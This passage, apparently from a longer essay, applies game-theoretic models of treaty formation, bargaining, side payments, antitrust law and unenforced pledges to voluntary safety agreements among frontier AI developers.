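Making safety work cheaper does not necessarily increase the share of the possible gain that signatories secure. If the cost of every level of work halves in the quadratic example, everyone does twice as much, but three developers still sign and the share stays the same. In another of Karp and Simon's cases, each developer can do at most one unit of work, at a fixed price. At $2.5 million, the work is worthwhile for a group of three but not for a group of two, so three sign. At $1.5 million, it is worthwhile for two, so only two sign. The 40% price cut therefore reduces the total gain to five developers from $7.5 million to $7 million.

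Stability depends more on how the cost of an additional unit of work changes as a developer does more. Karp and Simon explain this by splitting the effect of joining into two steps. A newcomer first raises its own work to the level of the existing members, at a loss to itself. Then all the members, including the newcomer, do somewhat more, and the newcomer gains from that. In the quadratic example, the nth member loses (n − 2)²/2 in the first step and always gains 1/2 in the second, so a fourth member would lose 2 to gain 0.5. If the cost of an additional unit rises at an accelerating rate, the members respond even less to a newcomer, and Karp and Simon prove that no group larger than two is stable.

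The opposite happens if the cost of an additional unit starts to rise more slowly. Suppose it rises as before up to four units, and a ninth as fast after that. Four signatories would still do four units each, but five would do 13 each. If one developer left the group of five, total safety would fall from 65 units to 17. That developer's payoff would be 16.5 whether it stayed or left, so all five sign, assuming that indifferent developers join.

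Safety testing might have costs like these if a developer that had built a good set of tests by hand could extend it cheaply by machine. Karp and Simon argue that such curves are common when there are several ways of doing the work, as when a country can cut emissions by replacing coal with gas, or cut them further with solar power. They use this example to dispute the pessimism of earlier work on treaties, which had relied on a few convenient cost formulas. They also warn that small changes in the numbers can determine whether a large group is stable. A group of three also remains stable in the levelling-off example, so the developers could still end up with only three signatories.

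The standard test also assumes that a developer looks only one step ahead. A developer that leaves a group of five expects the other four to stay, which would give it 16.5. But a group of four is not stable either. If a second member then left, the first would end up with 10.5, less than the 12.5 it gave up. Carraro and Siniscalco report that full membership can be an equilibrium when parties take such consequences into account. In the example with ten developers, a group of eight could hold together for the same reason, securing 76% of the possible gain instead of 12%. This works only if the second departure comes quickly, because the first developer to leave is much better off until then.

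Outsiders might also sign their own agreement. Carraro and Siniscalco describe models in which countries that reject one treaty can form another, and the usual result is several small groups. With ten developers, there could be three groups of three and one developer on its own. Total safety would be 28 instead of 16, and the developers would secure 36% of the possible gain. A second industry pledge alongside the first can therefore increase total safety.

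### When outsiders react

Outsiders in the quadratic example do one unit of work regardless of what the signatories do, because each unit is always worth $1 million to them. If each additional unit is worth less as the total grows, outsiders have reason to do less when others do more.

If each developer's benefit is 1.5Q − 0.05Q² instead of Q, and costs stay the same, each developer still does one unit without an agreement. If three signed, each signatory would do 2.1 units and each outsider would cut back to 0.7, for a total of 7.9, compared with 11 when the benefit was Q. But three would not sign, because the third would get 6.4 by joining and 7.0 by staying out. Only two sign, and total safety rises from 5 to 6.2, while the best level for the group is now 10.7. The agreement shrinks partly because additional safety is worth less, and partly because outsiders undo some of what the signatories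 add. Carraro and Siniscalco likewise find that the number of signatories depends crucially on how strongly outsiders respond.

An AI developer outside the agreement might instead do more safety work when signatories do more. If signatories publish thorough test results, customers may start to ask outsiders for the same. None of these treaty models shows which response is more likely in AI.

Losing customers threatens an agreement more directly. In the original quadratic example, a developer that joins a lone signatory raises its own payoff by only 0.5. If signing also slows the developer down, it loses business to the outsiders and gives up the business it could have won as an outsider. If these losses total more than $500,000, no group of signatories is stable.

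Customers could also reward signing. In the original example, a developer that leaves a group of five gains $4 million. If buyers trusted signatories so much more that leaving would cost it over $4 million in business, all five would stay. *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) draws the same contrast between two kinds of agreement. Stable groups are typically small when outsiders benefit from the group's growth, as they do from cleaner air or a cartel's high prices. When growth harms outsiders, as it does with a trade bloc's tariffs, they want to join, and in most models everyone does.

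### When the least careful developer sets the level

The discussion so far has assumed that each developer's safety work adds to the others'. For some goods, though, the benefit to everyone depends on the smallest contribution. A dyke, for example, protects an island only as well as its lowest stretch. Caparrós and Finus study agreements over these "weakest-link" goods.

Suppose each of the five developers receives 5m − x²/2, where x is the amount of safety work it does and m is the lowest amount any of them does. If the other four do five units each, the fifth would save 4.5 by dropping to four units but lose 5 because m would fall by one, so it prefers to match the others. When all five do five units, each gets 12.5, the same as full cooperation gave them before. Staying out of the agreement brings no gain, because no developer can benefit from a higher level of safety than it provides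 itself.

Caparrós and Finus conclude that identical players do not even need to coordinate their policies. That is true if they expect the best from one another. But everyone doing one unit is also an equilibrium, because a developer that moved up to two units alone would spend another $1.5 million and get nothing for it. An agreement could help simply by letting each developer know what to expect from the rest, but it might not always work. In an experiment by Caparrós, Blanco and Finus (2025), *Institution formation in weakest-link games*, standard theory predicted that players who could form an institution would always reach the efficient outcome. They didn't, and only a model with imperfectly rational players could explain the results.

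The problem is harder when developers are unequal, because the one with the least to gain from safety limits what the whole group can achieve. Suppose a higher common standard is worth 4 to each of five developers. Meeting it costs four of them 1 each but costs the fifth 11, perhaps because its older systems are hard to test. The standard is worth 20 in total and costs 15, so adopting it is efficient. But the fifth developer would lose 7 by complying, and nobody benefits unless it does.

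The other four each gain 3 and could compensate it. Two of them can offer at most 6, which is too little, so at least three must contribute, and deciding who pays repeats the laboratory problem. If three pay, each keeps 0.67, while the fourth keeps the full 3. If each of the four leaves it to chance whether to contribute, they raise enough about 36% of the time.

Caparrós and Finus find that agreements among unequal players fail without such payments, but that even full membership can be stable with them. The same is possible in the example. If compliance cost the fifth developer 15 instead of 11, it would need 11 in compensation. Three contributors could not afford that, but four could, so each of the four would know that the deal depended on it. Differences between developers can then help sustain an agreement as long as the costs are known, but a developer that expects compensation has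 an incentive to exaggerate its costs.

### Testing, research and a pause

Safety adds up for some measures and depends on the weakest link for others. Which applies can also vary with the danger a measure is meant to prevent.

When the danger is an accident, the safety benefits of each developer's pre-release testing mostly add up. If five developers each run an independent 1% risk of a disaster, the chance of at least one is 4.9%. If one of them eliminates its risk, the chance falls to 3.9%, and everyone benefits. The quadratic example fits this case fairly well, and so does its prediction that few will sign.

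Deliberate misuse is different because someone who wants help with a cyberattack can look for the system with the weakest safeguards, so testing by four careful developers achieves little if the fifth is careless. This resembles the weakest-link case, except that the careless developer may not suffer much from an attack on somebody else, while it keeps all the money it saved on testing. It will match the others' standard only if it expects misuse to hurt its own business, for instance through lawsuits or new regulation.

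Published safety research adds up as well, since any developer can use a result that another has paid for. If the signatories keep their results to themselves, outsiders have a reason to join. Carraro and Siniscalco discuss attaching joint research of this kind to environmental treaties. They note that members may not want everyone to join, because the research gives them an advantage over competitors that shrinks with every new member. Secrecy is also a problem for AI safety because a method for preventing dangerous behaviour protects the public most when every developer uses it, including those that haven't signed.

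A capability pause, in which developers stop training more powerful systems for a time, depends on the weakest link if its purpose is to prevent anyone from building a particular kind of system, because one developer that continues can defeat it. The reassuring result for identical players does not apply here, because the developer that continues may also take the lead in the market. Suppose a complete pause is worth V to each developer, and being the only one to continue is worth L. Each will match the others' restraint only if V is larger than L. Developers that take the danger seriously may find that it is, but a single one that doesn't is enough to undo the pause. If the purpose is only to gain time by slowing the industry down, each developer's restraint adds something, so a partial pause still has value.

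### Bargaining over automation

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) applies similar reasoning to how many workers companies replace with AI. The externality is lost demand rather than accidents. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, and every firm in the sector shares the lost sales. A firm that automates keeps all the savings but bears only its own share of the lost sales, so firms automate more than is good even for their own profits.

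Let s be the saving from automating one task, ℓ the sales that the whole sector loses as a result, and k a measure of how quickly further tasks become harder to automate. If M of N firms agree to maximise their joint profit, each automates a fraction

(s − Mℓ/N)/k

of its tasks. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give an illustration in which AI costs 30% of a worker's wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and 30% of lost wages are replaced from other sources. With five firms, and k equal to the wage, each firm acting alone automates 63% of its tasks. Three firms in an agreement automate 49% each, and all five together would choose 35%. Only an agreement that includes everyone reaches the level that is best for the firms.

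Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that such an agreement will not form, even if negotiating is free. Each firm gains by automating more, whatever the others do, so it would break a non-binding promise. The harm any one firm causes is spread too thinly to prompt a negotiation. Rivals cannot observe a firm's level of automation well enough to write a contract about it. Automation is also expensive to reverse, so the threat of later punishment cannot undo it. They conclude that only a tax on automation would fully correct the problem.

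Only the objection about broken promises follows directly from their equations, and it concerns compliance. If contracts were enforceable, their model would support a less pessimistic conclusion than the one they draw. In the illustration, a firm that ignored lost sales completely would automate 70% of its tasks. A firm acting alone would automate 7 percentage points less than that, a member of a group of three 21 points less, and a member of a group of five 35 points less. These reductions are in the same proportion as the one, three and five units of safety work in the quadratic example, and the payoffs have the same form. So three of the five firms would sign a binding agreement and secure 45% of the possible gain in profits.

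Their other objections apply unevenly to AI safety. Thinly spread harm makes negotiation much harder in a sector with hundreds of employers than among a handful of frontier developers, each of which could cause a disaster large enough to get its rivals' attention. Rivals' actions are hard to observe in both cases, since safety testing also happens inside the company. Whether a choice can be reversed depends on the safety measure. A developer that skimps on testing before one release can test more thoroughly before the next, but it cannot take back a model that others have already downloaded, and rivals that paused while it kept training may not be able to catch up.

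## Bargaining rules and agreement terms that might bring everyone in

In most of the models so far, each developer gets one chance to join. Real negotiators can reopen talks, pay a reluctant party, or write an agreement that takes effect only if everyone signs. Theorists disagree about how much these options help, and the central question is whether a party can permanently refuse to join.

### Two players, and more than two

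Ellingsen and Paltseva's 2016 paper, *Confining the Coase Theorem*, gives contracts a better chance of working than Dixit and Olson did. Under their rules, as Okada (2018) explains in *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract*, players first decide whether to take part. The participants then propose contracts and decide independently which ones to sign. A contract binds only if everyone who might pay or receive money under it has signed. Ellingsen and Paltseva consider only "consistent" equilibria. Roughly, at every stage the players avoid any equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another one, so bad coordination cannot cause a failure.

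An efficient outcome is guaranteed only when there are two players, and in some situations a larger group cannot reach one. When the benefit is shared, this is because a player that refuses to join a two-player agreement leaves the other without a partner, so there is no agreement to free-ride on. With three or more players, the rest can still reach an agreement, and the player that refuses can free-ride on it.

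Okada repeats one of their examples. In round figures, four developers have $10 million each, and every $1 million that any of them spends on safety is worth $400,000 to each of the four. If all four spend everything, each ends up with $16 million. If one stays out, the other three get back $1.2 million between them for every million they spend, so they spend everything. They end up with $12 million each and the outsider with $22 million. Two developers would get back only $800,000 between them per million, so they would spend nothing. Three therefore take part, and the four have $58 million in total instead of $64 million.

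In the laboratory example, three signatories were enough for an efficient outcome. Here the fourth developer's money would also do some good, but nobody can persuade that developer to spend it. Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) draw the same contrast. When the shared good is all-or-nothing, some equilibria are efficient, and no group of players can do better by changing their decisions together. When players can provide any amount of the good, Saijo and Yamato (1999) showed that full participation is not an equilibrium. Better rules for the developers who attend cannot solve this problem on their own, since the outsider benefits from not attending.

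### When signatories can exclude outsiders

Ellingsen and Paltseva's 2011 working paper is about benefits that members can withhold from others. The 2016 result for two players does not apply to the two island families who failed to buy the better electricity cable, because in the 2016 model players sign contracts before anyone acts. Ellingsen and Paltseva say it is not known whether such contracts also lead to efficiency when players can renegotiate along the way.

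In the general version of the island model, identical firms choose whether to join a club, the members build a facility, and outsiders then buy access to it. If the members could permanently exclude outsiders, every firm would join. But once the facility exists, the members can make money by selling access, so nobody believes they will refuse.

Let λ be the share of the value of access that an outsider keeps after paying for it. A club of m firms out of n builds a facility of quality

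2[m + (1 − λ)(n − m)].

The club counts the full benefit to each member, but only the fraction 1 − λ of each outsider's benefit that it can charge for. A facility of quality q is worth q to every firm and costs q²/4, plus a small fixed cost that the table omits. With five firms, the best quality is 10.

| Share of the value that an outsider keeps | Firms that join | Quality of the facility | Share of the possible gain |
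|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 100% |
| 60% | 4 | 8.8 | 99% |
| 75% | 2 | 5.5 | 80% |
| 90% | 2 | 4.6 | 71% |

Exclusion therefore helps a good deal even when the members will eventually sell access. All five firms join as long as an outsider keeps less than about 56% of the value. AI developers that shared a testing laboratory might bring everyone in by charging outsiders to use it, although they could not charge anyone for the public trust it created.

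### Reopening the talks

Okada (2022), in *Dynamic bargaining with voluntary participation and externalities*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In his model, players negotiate over many rounds. At the start of each round, every player still outside decides whether to join, and players who have joined never leave. One participant, chosen at random, proposes a contract, which takes effect only if all the participants accept it. It then stays in force until they agree on a replacement. After each round, the talks have some probability of ending for good, which leaves the latest contract in place.

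In the earlier example of four developers with $10 million each, suppose that one stays away. If the other three sign, the total is $58 million, and a later round can raise it to $64 million by bringing in the absentee. With an equal split of the extra $6 million, the three end up with $13.5 million each and the absentee with $23.5 million. But if the three sign nothing and wait for the fourth, they can expect $16 million each. Waiting is better for them unless the talks have more than about a 56% chance of collapsing before the next round. When the three would wait, the absentee gains nothing by staying away, so it attends from the start.

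This argument extends the reasoning behind the adjourned laboratory meeting to contracts that the parties can reopen after signing. Okada proves that if the probability of collapse is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which everyone joins in the first round. The threshold depends on the payoffs. In the quadratic example with five developers, four would wait for the fifth only if the probability of collapse was below 25%.

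He also proves a stronger result about every equilibrium in which players don't randomise and respond only to the current membership and contract, except the one in which nobody ever joins. In each of these equilibria, unless the talks end first, the group keeps growing and includes everyone after at most as many rounds as there are players. The result requires each newcomer to raise the combined payoff of the group and itself. The quadratic example meets this condition, but the laboratory example doesn't, because a fourth signatory adds nothing to the total, which leaves no extra gain to attract it.

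The group's growth also depends on the existing contract staying in force while the parties negotiate a new one. In the quadratic example, a developer outside a group of four receives $16.5 million. If the contract lapsed and all five started again as equals, the developer would receive $12.5 million, so it would stay out. It joins if the contract stands and the five share only the additional gain, because it then receives $18.5 million. Okada acknowledges in his 2018 paper that the result fails if contracts last only one round.

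That late joiner ends up with $7.5 million more than each of the four who signed before it, so renegotiation can be efficient without being fair. In *The Efficiency Principle in Non-Cooperative Coalitional Bargaining*, an earlier paper on a different bargaining game, Okada found that the prospect of renegotiation can lead some players to form a smaller group first and profit from doing so.

### Whether a refusal can be final

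The models of Okada and of Ellingsen and Paltseva all assume enforceable contracts and players who know one another's payoffs. In Okada's model, a player that declines to join faces the same choice again next round and cannot rule out joining later, whereas Ellingsen and Paltseva let it stay out for good.

An appendix to the 2011 paper shows that the outcome depends on whether firms can leave the talks. If joining is irreversible, a firm that declines can always change its mind, and there are enough rounds, the only equilibrium in the club model is fully efficient, much as in Okada's model. But if any firm can leave the talks and stay away until after the date by which the members must build the facility, the outcome is the same as with one round, however many rounds there are. Ellingsen and Paltseva reject the first version because it forces reluctant parties to keep negotiating. The two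 sides largely agree about what follows from each assumption, but they disagree about which one should be called "voluntary".

An AI developer's refusal may be final even if it is brief, because some safety measures have to be in place before a particular model is released. A developer that avoids all talks until the release date has permanently refused those measures for that model, whatever it signs afterwards. Okada's assumption is more plausible for lasting arrangements such as a common testing standard, where a developer that stays out loses something every month and its rivals can wait. His other assumption, that nobody leaves after joining, is hard to satisfy without an authority to enforce the contracts.

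### A clause that requires everyone to sign

A minimum participation clause means that an agreement takes effect only if a stated number of parties join. Suppose the five developers considering the laboratory write a clause that requires all five. Each developer then has reason to sign once the other four have, because it gains $2 million if it joins and nothing if it refuses.

If one developer refuses anyway, the other four can abandon the project and get nothing, or they can drop the clause, build the laboratory and gain $1.5 million each. They will drop the clause, and the developer that refused will get a $4 million benefit for free. If it expects this, it will refuse. The threat to abandon the project therefore isn't credible unless something binds the four to carry it out.

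Ellingsen and Paltseva make the same point about the island. One family could announce that it will buy a cable only if the other shares the cost, but if the other refused, it would usually have no reason to keep its word. They acknowledge that a strong reputation or an outside authority might make the announcement believable.

The signatories cannot bind themselves with an ordinary contract, because they can change it if they all agree. They could instead each deposit $2 million with a third party, which would keep the money if they went ahead without all five developers. Going ahead would then cost each of the four $500,000 overall, so they would give up the laboratory. But the third party would receive nothing if they gave up, so it would agree to release them for $1 million each. The deposit therefore works only if the third party refuses to bargain. Even then, if the fifth developer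 refuses to join for some reason unrelated to money, the other four lose a laboratory that would have brought them a total of $6 million.

A clause that requires only three signatories needs no such support, since two developers would not build the laboratory anyway. It doesn't make anyone else join, though it may help the three see that the project depends on them.

A regulator can supply the missing threat. Brau and Carraro (2010), in *The design of voluntary agreements in oligopolistic markets*, study polluting firms that can avoid a stricter policy, such as a carbon tax, by signing an agreement with an environmental regulator. In the laboratory example, suppose the government plans a rule that would cost each developer $3 million, and promises to drop it if all five sign. A developer that refuses while the other four build the laboratory now gets $1 million, rather than the $2 million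 it would get by signing, so it signs. The four never have to abandon a project that benefits them, because the government carries out the threat. However, the developers must believe that the government would impose the rule even if four of the five had cooperated.

Brau and Carraro find that without an industry-wide target, no agreement forms when outsiders benefit as much as signatories. If the regulator sets such a target and the agreement fails unless the firms meet it, some firms sign even though others free-ride.

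### Paying a developer to join

Side payments are transfers between the parties, in money or anything else of value. Developers might prefer to offer computing capacity or help with safety tests. Whether a payment can bring in an outsider depends on how much the outsider's participation adds. When four developers build the laboratory, the fifth would want at least $4 million to join, but its joining creates no new gain to fund that payment.

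The quadratic example has such a gain. Four signatories can together pay the fifth developer $4 million to join, which brings its payoff up to the $16.5 million it had as an outsider. Each of the four keeps $11.5 million, compared with $9 million if the fifth stays out.

Every developer would rather be paid to join an agreement than pay others to join. Suppose everyone knows that each latecomer can obtain $16.5 million. Two developers would still be willing to start an agreement and pay the other three to join. Each of the two would pay $6 million and be left with $6.5 million, which is more than the $4.5 million it would have without any agreement. A third developer would refuse to share the bill, because it would receive only $9.8 million as a payer. The outcome is efficient, since each of the five does five units of work. But nothing determines which two developers pay, and either would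 do better by leaving and asking for payment itself. Side payments therefore need binding contracts even more than the original agreement did.

Payments can also come from the party that stays out. On the island, the family that refuses to invest could promise to contribute 1.5 if the other buys the better cable. If the promise is binding, the buyer chooses the better cable, because it yields 5.5 and the cheaper one yields 5. The family that refused ends up with 10.5 instead of 10. Ellingsen and Paltseva concede that the inefficiency in their example would disappear under this rule, but they doubt that such promises always lead to efficiency.

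The rules for making offers also affect who gains. Okada discusses a model by Jackson and Wilkie in which players can make binding promises to pay each other without anyone's consent. In one case, a steel mill's smoke harms a laundry, and halving the mill's output would raise their combined profit by 0.25. The laundry promises the mill just enough to cover the mill's loss and keeps the whole gain. Okada thinks an equal split would be more natural if both had to consent to the deal.

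### Benefits reserved for signatories

A benefit that only signatories receive makes staying out less attractive. In the laboratory example, the fifth developer gives up $2 million by joining, so any private benefit worth more than that would bring it in.

The same benefit may not be enough to expand the group beyond three. Suppose the benefit is worth $2.25 million to each signatory once the laboratory opens. In a group of five, each receives $4.25 million and would get $4 million by leaving, so all five stay. But an outsider that joined a group of three would receive $3.75 million, less than the $4 million it already has. Both three and five are therefore stable. If an enforceable clause required at least four signatories, a group of three would no longer be stable. The fourth developer would sign because the laboratory could not open without it, and the fifth would sign to get the private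 benefit.

Brau and Carraro find a similar pattern under fairly general conditions. When outsiders receive only part of the benefit from an agreement, the agreement needs a minimum participation rule to survive, and once enough firms have signed to meet the rule, the rest sign too. The regulator can make sure that outsiders get less, as when British firms that signed climate agreements received an 80% cut in an energy levy. Unlike the owners of a shared facility, a government that offers a tax reduction also has no reason to sell the benefit to outsiders later.

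Signatories may want to keep a valuable benefit to themselves. Brau and Carraro warn that signatories have an incentive to limit the number of members, and advise regulators against closed membership. An AI agreement that offered its members early access to safety research would need a rule letting any developer that meets the terms join.

### Asking developers one at a time

In the laboratory example, a fixed order of decisions produced an efficient outcome but rewarded the developers that refused first. Ellingsen and Paltseva examine a different sequence, in which the first firm to set up a club offers membership to the others one by one. Each firm that joins improves the club's facility, so later firms can expect to gain more by staying out, and the founder has to offer them more to join.

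With five firms and outsiders that keep half the value of access, the founder would receive 9 by building the facility alone, 9.25 by signing up one other firm, and 9 by signing up two. It signs up only one because it would have to pay each of two partners 3.5, instead of the 3 that one alone would accept. The facility then has a quality of 7, compared with 10 when the five firms decide at the same time and split the payoff equally. The five firms still secure 91% of the possible gain. The loss is modest because the founder earns money by selling access to the three outsiders, which gives it a reason to build a good facility.

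An organiser recruiting AI developers might also find that later developers demand more to join. Announcing each new signatory encourages the others to join if they want to be part of a successful agreement, but it also signals that the agreement will probably go ahead without them.

### Fixing the terms before anyone joins

In the quadratic example, fixing the terms in advance reduces participation, although developers might find it easier to sign an agreement whose terms they already know. When signatories bargain after joining, each has a reason to stay because the others would cut back if it left. Requiring three units of work from every signatory, however many sign, removes that reason. A developer that joins then gains $2 million from its two extra units of work but pays $4 million for them. This leaves it $2 million worse off whatever the others do, so nobody signs.

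Modest fixed terms, combined with a benefit reserved for signatories, can achieve more than ambitious terms that attract only a few developers. If the agreement requires L units from each signatory, joining costs a developer a net (L − 1)²/2 million dollars. A reserved benefit worth slightly more than $2 million to each developer would therefore bring in all five at three units each. Each would receive $10.5 million, not counting that benefit, and together they would secure 75% of the possible gain, compared with 45% when three signatories bargained freely. To get all five to accept the efficient level of five units, the benefit would have to be worth more than $8 million to each.

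Brau and Carraro likewise find that when firms choose their own pollution cuts under an agreement, a regulator can improve the agreement by requiring a minimum cut from each signatory. In some cases the requirement even raises the firms' profits, because it leads them to produce less, as a cartel would. Customers then bear part of the agreement's cost.

### What competition law allows

Competition law exists largely to prevent that last effect, so it limits what rival developers may agree on. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains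 that agreements to limit output are a standard example, and that a joint pause is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

Other kinds of cooperation look less like a limit on output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists several, including joint safety tests, reports of incidents and near misses, and shared computing capacity for safety work. These would still raise antitrust questions if developers exchanged commercially sensitive information. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests they may have feared that sharing unreleased models would draw closer attention from regulators.

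The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme, summarised by Felstead, in which developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, which pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the danger has fallen below an agreed threshold. Versions of this "coordinated pausing" proposal differ in their degree of commitment.

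| Form of pause | How it works | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Common auditor | Each developer signs its own contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Intermediate, because one developer's failed test still stops a rival's work |
| Formal agreement | Developers promise one another to pause | High, because a court could treat it as illegal per se |

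The features that would make a pause effective also increase its legal risk. A developer will hesitate to stop unless it knows that its rivals have promised to stop too, that someone will check, and that cheating has consequences. Felstead points out that these features also help prove that the developers have made an agreement. A binding minimum participation clause would therefore add to the legal risk of an agreement to pause. It would be much less of a problem in a contract to build a testing laboratory, since the laboratory does not by itself restrict what anyone sells.

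Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This statement resembles a participation clause, but it is not an agreement until someone accepts it. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it goes further. Felstead argues that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but that the other project would presumably have to consent to the assistance, which could turn the promise into an agreement between competitors. Paying a rival to delay a model seems to carry at least as much antitrust risk.

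Good intentions may not protect the developers. An American engineering association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards pauses triggered by safety tests, since the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state attorneys general who can sue even if the federal government does not. Even an agreement that would survive in court can fail because the parties fear having to defend it. When developers left joining to chance, a fixed cost of $37,000 was enough to keep everyone away from the laboratory talks, and antitrust advice could easily cost more than that.

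The government could reduce this uncertainty without compelling anyone to join. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and by June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry into new ones. Developers can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific proposal in advance. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not cover a joint pause. Felstead proposes that Congress amend it to allow temporary restrictions tied to specific safety triggers.

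A law that required developers to stop at defined capability thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. It would also remove the participation stage for the developers it covered. Felstead considers action by Congress the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

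## What a promise without enforcement can change

Most of the bargains so far relied on enforceable contracts. AI developers may not have one, either because competition law makes a binding agreement risky or because no court or regulator would enforce the agreement they have. Backward induction then has to start with the compliance stage, in which each signatory decides whether to keep its promise.

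### A pledge that holds and one that collapses

When the testing laboratory has exactly three signatories, each has promised a third of the $10 million cost. If one of them keeps its money, the other two drop the project, and that signatory loses the $0.67 million it would have gained by paying. Each signatory therefore prefers to keep its promise if the others keep theirs, which makes the agreement self-enforcing.

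This depends on the size of the group and the timing of the payments. If one of four signatories fails to pay its $2.5 million share, it still gets the laboratory, because the other three will build it anyway. Now suppose there are three signatories, and two have already spent their $3.33 million each on construction when the third refuses to pay. The two will cover the missing $3.33 million themselves, because the finished laboratory is worth $8 million to them together, and the third will get a benefit worth $4 million without paying. An account that releases the money only when all three have paid would prevent this.

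In the quadratic example, by contrast, one of three signatories gains $2 million by secretly returning to a single unit of safety work ($8.5 million instead of $6.5 million). A developer's second and third units always cost it more than they bring it, so doing one unit is its dominant choice, meaning the best one whatever the others do. All three signatories therefore cheat, and everyone's payoff returns to $4.5 million. Since nobody will carry out the promise, signing it costs nothing and all five developers may as well sign, so a long list of signatories is no evidence of extra safety work.

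*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) offers two tests for promises of this kind. Cheap talk in the paper's sense is also impossible to verify, but it may still change what the listener believes. A promise is self-committing if the speaker wants to keep it once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. The quadratic pledge fails both tests, because a developer that plans to cheat would still like its rivals to do three units.

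The laboratory pledge is self-committing. If contributions are refunded when the project fails, a signatory also has no reason to lie, because one that plans not to pay gains nothing from the others' willingness to pay. Without refunds, each signatory needs to be at least 83% sure that both others will pay, and a believable promise from each of them could provide that confidence.

### Promises that are true but suspect

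Some promises pass the first test but fail the second. Farrell and Rabin's example is a pair of hunters who each get 9 if both hunt a stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts the stag, he gets 0 and the other, who has the rabbits to himself, gets 8. A hunter who announces that he will hunt the stag wants to do so if his partner believes him. But he would like his partner to believe it even if he is going after rabbits, because 8 is better than 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that the announcement therefore conveys no information. Farrell and Rabin thought his argument was strong but suspected that talking would help anyway.

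Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, tested this with students in Barcelona, who played games with the same structure for money. One player in each pair first sent a written message about an intended action. When the message announced the efficient but risky action, senders and receivers each chose it 94% of the time. Without messages, players chose it only 35% of the time. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma, in which cheating is dominant, as in the quadratic example. Senders promised to cooperate 80% of the time, but senders and receivers defected in 90% of their choices. An unenforced promise can thus help people coordinate on an outcome they would want to stick to, but it does little when cheating is dominant.

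The stag hunt result is less secure than the 94% figure suggests. When senders had to choose their action before writing the message, those who promised the risky action had chosen it only about half the time, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from those without messages. This matters for AI pledges because a developer may have fixed its training plans before it signs. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton let both players send messages at once. According to Charness, their players announced the efficient action 81% of the time and chose it 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. Clark, Kay and Sefton agree with Aumann that agreements are fragile when each player wants the other to cooperate whatever it plans to do itself.

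Talk can also help before anyone joins, when five developers have to work out which three will pay for the laboratory. In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, Farrell (1987) studied firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. He showed that free announcements improve coordination but cannot make it complete if the firms' interests conflict even slightly. The conflict over the laboratory is large because outsiders get six times as much as signatories, so all five developers may announce that they are staying out.

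### The threat of going back to no agreement

Repetition can give even the quadratic pledge some force. Suppose the game repeats every period, and everyone sees what the others did after each round. The three signatories do three units each until one of them cheats. After that, everyone does one unit forever. Economists call this a grim trigger strategy.

Write δ for the weight that a developer puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. Cheating gains it $2 million now and costs it $2 million in every later period, because it receives 4.5 instead of 6.5. It keeps its promise if

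2 ≤ 2δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 1/2.

The same threshold applies to a group of any size. When n signatories do n units each, one that cheats gains (n − 1)²/2 at once and loses the same amount in every later period. Repetition could therefore keep all five developers at five units each, whereas the earlier limit was three signatories. Under the grim trigger, the others stop cooperating altogether instead of continuing at a lower level. If they also treat a refusal to join as a breach, nobody gains by staying out.

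The weight δ depends on both the interest rate and the chance that the game continues. If a period is a year and developers discount the future only because of interest, δ is at least one half at any interest rate up to 100%. But a developer that sees a 60% chance that its next model will settle the race for good has a δ of at most 0.4, so the threat does not deter it. If rivals take k periods to notice a breach, the condition tightens to δᵏ ≥ 1/2, so a delay of four periods raises the required weight to 0.84.

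A longer future can also make the original agreement harder to reach. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* models countries that first bargain over a deal and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma to enforce it. It argues that the two problems interact in a way that contradicts the usual view that a long future helps cooperation. The quadratic example suggests one reason: if the terms will last for years, a developer has more to gain by holding out for a smaller share of the work.

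### Would the injured parties carry out the punishment?

Once a developer has cheated, the grim trigger costs each injured developer $2 million in every period, so they would rather forgive the cheat and start again. If the cheat expects this, the threat of punishment won't deter it. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has published a version of this objection about environmental treaties. It concludes that a self-enforcing treaty must be renegotiation-proof, meaning that the parties would not all prefer to abandon its punishments when they are due.

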